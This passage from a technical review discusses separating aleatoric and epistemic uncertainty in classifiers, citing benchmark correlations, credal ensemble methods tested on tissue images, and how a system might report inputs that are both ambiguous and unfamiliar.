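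Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that this rarely happens in practice. They applied the formula to twelve methods on ImageNet, and the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic parts was at least 0.78 for all of them. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. A system with a threshold on each part would therefore tend to flag the same images for both reasons.

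Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet and so less familiar to the classifier. Using a related formula, Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. Any correlation beyond that seems to come from the methods.

Two unrelated scores did better. The correlation between the Mahalanobis distance and an ordinary classifier's uncertainty was only 0.15, and the Mahalanobis distance had no relation to how much human annotators disagreed about an image. Mucsányi and colleagues consider such pairs promising, but a low correlation is necessary for separation and does not prove it, since two random numbers are also uncorrelated. The Mahalanobis method was the best at detecting outliers in their main test, but it had trained on the same kind and strength of image corruption used in that test. Its advantage disappeared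 when the corruption was one level stronger.

The method of Mukhoti and colleagues came last in the main test, with an AUROC of 67.5%, so its clear result on digits did not carry over. The test is hard for any method that separates the two uncertainties, because the outliers were corrupted photographs of known classes. Blurring a photograph can make it both less familiar and more ambiguous, so a score that leaves out ambiguity might miss part of the change.

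Estimates of aleatoric uncertainty were not especially accurate either. Their rank correlation with the annotators' disagreement was between 0.37 and 0.46 for almost all the methods. All these networks had trained on the full datasets. De Jong and colleagues (2024) ran a follow-up with less training data, where lack of knowledge should contribute more to the uncertainty.

#### A recent test on tissue images

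*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) introduces CreDRO, a method meant to make disagreement between networks more informative. The networks in an ordinary ensemble differ mainly in their random starting points, whereas in CreDRO each network concentrates on a different share of the hardest training examples, ranging from the hardest half to the full training set. The lowest and highest probabilities that the networks give each label define a credal set, which contains every combination of label probabilities within those ranges. Epistemic uncertainty is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest.

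This measure can miss differences in how much the networks disagree. Suppose the only labels are "cat" and "dog". Over a probability range of 0.5 to 0.9 for "cat", the highest entropy is 1 bit and the lowest is 0.47 bits. A range of 0.1 to 0.9 gives the same two values, even though some networks now strongly favour "dog".

Wang and colleagues trained several such systems on tissue images from three medical centres and tested them on images from two others, which used different makes of scanner. The systems rejected the images with the highest epistemic uncertainty first. Useful estimates should have raised accuracy on the remaining images. CreDRO did best, but with CreDE, an earlier credal method, accuracy fell as the system rejected more images, evidently because it was discarding many correct answers while keeping errors.

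The same kind of estimate had worked well for detecting outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, CreDE separated scenes from ID images with an AUROC of 91.8%, compared with 90.0% for an ordinary ensemble. The datasets differ, so this result doesn't explain the failure on tissue images. The tissue test measures only whether the answers were right, so even CreDRO's better result doesn't show that the images it rejected were unfamiliar rather than ambiguous.

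In another experiment, which bears more directly on separating the two kinds of uncertainty, Wang and colleagues replaced some of the CIFAR-10 training labels with wrong ones. CreDRO became worse at detecting house numbers as outliers, with AUROC falling from 96.6% with clean labels to 92.2% with 10% noise and 88.9% with 20%. Label noise is the textbook source of aleatoric uncertainty, yet it weakened an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The noise may have done this by damaging the networks' learned features, so the result does not prove that the estimate mixes the two uncertainties. Either way, a designer cannot assume that noisy labels will affect only the report of ambiguity.

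### Inputs that are both ambiguous and unfamiliar

If a hospital installs a new scanner and its first image is badly blurred, the system needs to report both ambiguity and novelty. If it reports only ambiguity, a second reader examines the image but nobody checks whether the classifier works with the scanner. If it reports only novelty, the engineers may add images from the scanner to the training data, but the blurred image will still be hard to read.

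*JUCAL* (2026) describes what an ideal set of predictions would look like in each case. With several networks and three labels, the patterns are roughly these:

- If the input is clear and familiar, all the networks favour the same label.
- If it is only ambiguous, they agree that the labels are about equally likely.
- If it is only unfamiliar, each is confident but they choose different labels.
- If it is both, their predictions vary widely, and some are confident while others are undecided.

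The average prediction could be one third for each label in every case but the first, so the system has to keep the individual predictions to tell these cases apart. The paper's method adjusts aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together, using two settings. Given the high correlations Mucsányi and colleagues measured, real networks often won't produce such distinct patterns without some adjustment.

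The designs above differ in how well they can report both reasons at once. BCOPS cannot, because a set cannot be empty and also contain several labels. U2C can in principle, since a vector such as (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) combines a high "unknown" entry with a tie between the known labels. That tie is meaningful if the input is a scan of a known disease, but not if it is an image of an aeroplane. Using two separate scores is the simplest solution, although the ambiguity score is less trustworthy when the input is unfamiliar. In that case, it may be safest to report that the input is unfamiliar and that its ambiguity is unknown.

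A combination of reasons may call for an action that neither reason would justify alone. Lenders and colleagues built a two-label system that checks whether a prediction is uncertain and whether it is unfair to a demographic group. It rejects predictions that are only uncertain, and usually those that are only unfair, and it shows a reviewer why it flagged a prediction as unfair. If a prediction is both, the system switches to the other label, on the assumption that the original was probably wrong. Switching labels would not help with an outlier from a new class, but the blurred scan also needs its own procedure. A reader can assess the image immediately while the engineers collect labelled images from the new scanner. If the scanner's images no longer score as unfamiliar after the classifier is retrained, but its prediction for this one is still uncertain, the remaining problem is ambiguity.
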